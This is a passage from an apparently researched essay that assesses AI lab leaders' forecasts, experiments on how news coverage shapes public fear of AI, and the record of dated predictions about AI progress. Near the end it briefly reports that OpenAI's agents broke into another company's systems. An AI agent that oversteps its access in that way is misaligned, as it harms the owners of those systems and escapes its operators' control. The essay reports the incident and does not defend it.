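| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p under 0.01) | Not tested | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not tested | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not tested | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

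The headlines about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction, without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In the first study, the headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of immediate harm. Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result favours the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, though the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cut-off for statistical significance. It deserves less weight because it did not reappear in the third study, which had more participants, each of whom rated every statement. Still, participants read five headlines only once, and the experiments can't rule out a small effect or one that builds up over years of news.

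The bigger limitation is that a member of the public can become more afraid of extinction and stay just as afraid of deepfakes, but lawmakers have a fixed number of hearing days and staff. Hours they spend on superintelligence can't go to biased hiring software. They also hear from lobbyists, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants did not. A legislature could therefore neglect present harms even if no voter or legislator had come to care less about them.

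Lawmakers' actions only partly support the critics. Senators in May 2023 asked mostly about present harms, and Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on known AI risks in the month before he vetoed SB 1047. Neither suggests that worry about catastrophe had crowded out all other concerns. The White House commitments of July 2023 are a better example for the critics, because companies promised to label AI-generated images only if they came from future, stronger models. Officials plainly knew about faked pictures, but the promise was too narrow, a problem that a survey of public concern would not have revealed.

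### What happens when people read about AI

Critics also object that describing AI models as if they were people, by writing that they "think" or "decide", leads readers to overestimate them. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 American participants between January and May 2026.

Each participant answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles and answered again. Some read about large language models and others about recommendation systems, such as the software that suggests films on Netflix. Hou and colleagues wrote two versions of each set. They wrote in one that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understood "the mechanisms behind them". Another 97 participants read unedited articles about AI's catastrophic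 dangers, including one that compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control and views of AI's overall impact on society, and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about danger, however, made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe.

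The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two explanations predict the data. The data on AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions had shifted than if they had not, while the data on safety testing were 37 times more probable. The safety testing result is also weaker because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading, always in the same order, so the questions could have caused part of the change.

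Reading alarming articles for an hour or less appeared to change some opinions but not others. The evidence was inconclusive on whether the articles made people more afraid of losing control of AI, and it favoured little or no change in their views on AI replacing workers.

These results suggest that content matters more than wording. If so, it would matter little whether Altman called GPT-4 "a tool, not a creature", and more whether he told people it was safe. But neither Hou and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi tested the leaders' two-part message. A direct test would tell some people that current models are limited, others that much stronger ones are coming, and a third group both, then ask them all how soon they wanted rules. It would also need to name Altman as the speaker, since most Americans distrust him.

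### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

Public beliefs are only half of calibration. If the leaders' forecasts were wrong, people were right to discount them.

Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate about biological weapons covered the period from July 2025 to July 2026. He forecast a substantial risk that AI could fill in all the missing steps, so testing the forecast requires evidence of whether models had become able to give that help. The absence of an attack would not prove him wrong.

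Anthropic's later safeguards suggest that the company thinks Amodei's forecast was roughly right. By January 2026, halfway through the forecast period, it was paying for filters to block dangerous answers, and Amodei wrote that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process. Companies don't usually pay to prevent a danger they don't believe in, but the filters also protect Anthropic's reputation. "Approaching" is also weaker than what Amodei had forecast, and Anthropic was assessing a prediction by its own chief executive.

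The best outside evidence is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks.

The trial and Amodei's claim are compatible. He was describing people with scientific training, while Hong and colleagues studied novices, who may struggle with practical skills that a chatbot can't give them. The models in the trial date from the very start of the period his claim covers, and later ones were stronger. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit. But lawmakers would have been misled if they had taken the 2023 warning to mean that any determined amateur would have a capable assistant by mid-2025.

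On the evidence so far, Amodei was right about the direction of change but may have expected it a little too soon. His August 2024 revision also suggests this. The revised forecast runs to August 2027, so its outcome is not yet known.

### Forecasts by Altman, Hassabis and others

Most of the leaders' other forecasts are about AI's abilities in general, and many have no firm date. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* quotes Hassabis as saying in early 2025 that AGI was "probably a handful of years away". A forecast that vague can't be proved wrong, so the ones below all have dates.

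| Forecast | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: AI agents will join the workforce in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of code by 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei, January 2025: models that get better than people at "almost everything" in two or three years | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
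| Altman, 2025: AGI during Trump's term | January 2029 | Open |
| Hassabis, 2026: AGI around 2030, perhaps as early as 2029 | 2029 to 2030 | Open |

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of the twelve predictions and counted one as correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Company leaders made three of the four incorrect predictions, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

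One in five is a bad record, but the count is harsh. It covers loud predictions, which are likely to be bolder than ordinary ones, and it treats a forecast that comes true a few months late the same as one that never comes true. Amodei's forecast about code, for example, looks late rather than absurd at Anthropic, where by June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's own software. Anthropic is only one company, though, and an unusually keen user of AI.

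Altman's forecast about agents is harder to judge because he did not say what joining the workforce would involve. Programmers were already using AI agents in 2025, but few companies had one that resembled a new employee. A generous reader could call the forecast half right, but a lawmaker deciding whether to prepare for job losses in 2025 would have been better off ignoring it.

The AGI forecasts have a similar problem, because Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans have, while OpenAI defines it as one that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. AGI could therefore arrive by OpenAI's definition while Hassabis still considered it years away. He has at least committed to a range of dates that people can check, and between 2025 and 2026 he moved its early end by only a year.

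### Todd's scoring and the complaint of 2025

The Axios article accused the whole industry of making promises it never had to keep. It said that when ChatGPT appeared, technology leaders predicted incredible advances within a few years, and that two years later they were predicting the same thing. Systems still miscounted the letters in long words and made things up. In an advertisement Google made for the Super Bowl, its Gemini model gave a false figure for Gouda's share of the world cheese market. The article concluded that a date a few years away is close enough to tempt people, but that most will forget it before it arrives.

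Todd reached nearly the opposite conclusion 20 months later. He found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, and that someone who assumed anything they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

His clearest evidence comes from a panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public to predict what will happen by specific dates. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most.

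| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours by April 2026 |
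| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Researchers did no better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people who had published at leading AI conferences, the median guess for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. OpenAI published its computer-checked solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had predicted the advance in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, called the prediction "pure fantasy".

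The AI Futures Project's forecasts turned out similarly. Its detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, described a very fast path to superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own project's predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Like the company leaders, they had overestimated progress but came closer than most people who had expected less.

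Todd's verdict should still be treated with some caution, because 18 months of fast progress would make anyone who always predicts fast progress look wise. He also has a stake in the result, since he writes about AGI for a living and argued in March 2025 that it might arrive by 2030, though he reports his own misses frankly. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment.

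His rule of thumb is also less favorable to the leaders than it first seems. Taking up to three times as long as predicted hardly matters for a six-month forecast. If the rule also held for longer forecasts, which Todd does not claim, the AGI Altman predicted could arrive as late as 2037, and the risk Amodei described to the Senate could take until 2032. A legislature would prepare quite differently for those dates than for the ones the leaders gave.

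Axios was right to complain that vague forecasts let leaders avoid being held to account, and some forecasts with specific dates failed. But it was wrong about the technology. A reader who concluded in early 2025 that the breakthroughs were never coming would have been much more wrong than one who believed the executives.

### Why executives need not have caused the public's mistakes

If Americans underrate current models and expected too little progress, Altman's remarks about the limits of ChatGPT and GPT-4 may well have contributed. But AI lab leaders were also forecasting rapid progress, and people who believed those forecasts would have expected slightly too much. By 2025 Altman had mostly stopped calling his models limited, and the public still expected too little.

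Superforecasters and AI researchers made the same mistake, though they had far more information than executives' interviews provide. Todd offers a mathematical reason for his own errors. When a score improves along a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Anyone who sees the first rise and expects another two points will badly underestimate what comes next, whether or not they have heard what AI lab leaders say.

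Personal experience also shaped what people believed about AI progress. Half of adults told Pew that they did not use chatbots, and those who did may have used weaker versions than the ones that solve research problems. The economy had not visibly changed. Someone who judged AI by a free chatbot and the local job market had sensible reasons to think that progress was modest. Disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 probably had the same effect, since users were reacting more to the product than to anything Altman said about it.

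Fear of AI also varies in ways that the leaders' words can't easily explain. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups were exposed to the same warnings from executives. Politics more likely explains the gap, since the president had embraced the industry and many of its leaders had embraced him. Feelings about AI also differ between countries, although the leading executives address the whole world. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that Gallup found more positive than negative feelings in 34 of 37 countries.

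The leaders may still have had an effect. Their statements reach people through news reports, and liberals and conservatives may read different ones. The alarming articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment changed opinions within a single session, so repeated warnings from the people who build AI could plausibly do the same. To find out, pollsters would need to question the same people before and after a prominent statement and compare those who heard about it with those who did not.

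The closest available evidence is two Quinnipiac polls from 2026. In March, 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 53% in late September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems and four of the industry's best-known leaders had called for a slowdown.
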